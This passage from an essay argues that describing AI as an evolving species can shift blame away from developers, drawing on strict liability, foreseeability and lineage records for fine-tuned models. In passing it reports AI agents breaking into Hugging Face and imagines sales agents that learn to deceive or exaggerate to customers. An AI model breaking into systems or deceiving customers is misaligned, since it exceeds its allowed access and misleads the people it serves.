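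The metaphor could help a company by drawing attention away from its decisions. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Max Tegmark described advanced AI as an alien type of being. A reader who pictures an alien may not ask why OpenAI set its agents impossible tasks or why the agents were able to communicate, both of which were decisions made by people. Similarly, if a company says its product "evolved" a habit of deceiving customers, it may sound as though nobody chose the sales targets that rewarded deception.

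The law does not excuse people because the thing that did the damage was alive. Under the common law, someone who keeps a tiger is generally liable if it mauls a visitor, however good the cage was. Aguirre wants this strict liability for AI developers, in the same essay that describes AI as a replacement species. Makers of live vaccines also engineer something that can evolve, and they still have a duty to monitor it.

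A literal claim about selection can even add to a developer's responsibility, because courts often ask whether a careful person would have foreseen the harm. A company might argue that it couldn't have known its sales agents would learn to exaggerate, but that would be harder to argue if its engineers had read Pilgrim and colleagues' market experiments.

Bryson's objection is harder to answer when nobody chose the trait that caused the harm. Suppose one developer releases a model, a second fine-tunes it, a third merges it with another, and a customer's software rewords its instructions every night for a year. Each engineered something, but each can blame the others. Lineage records would help by showing who made each change and who left the process running without checking the results.
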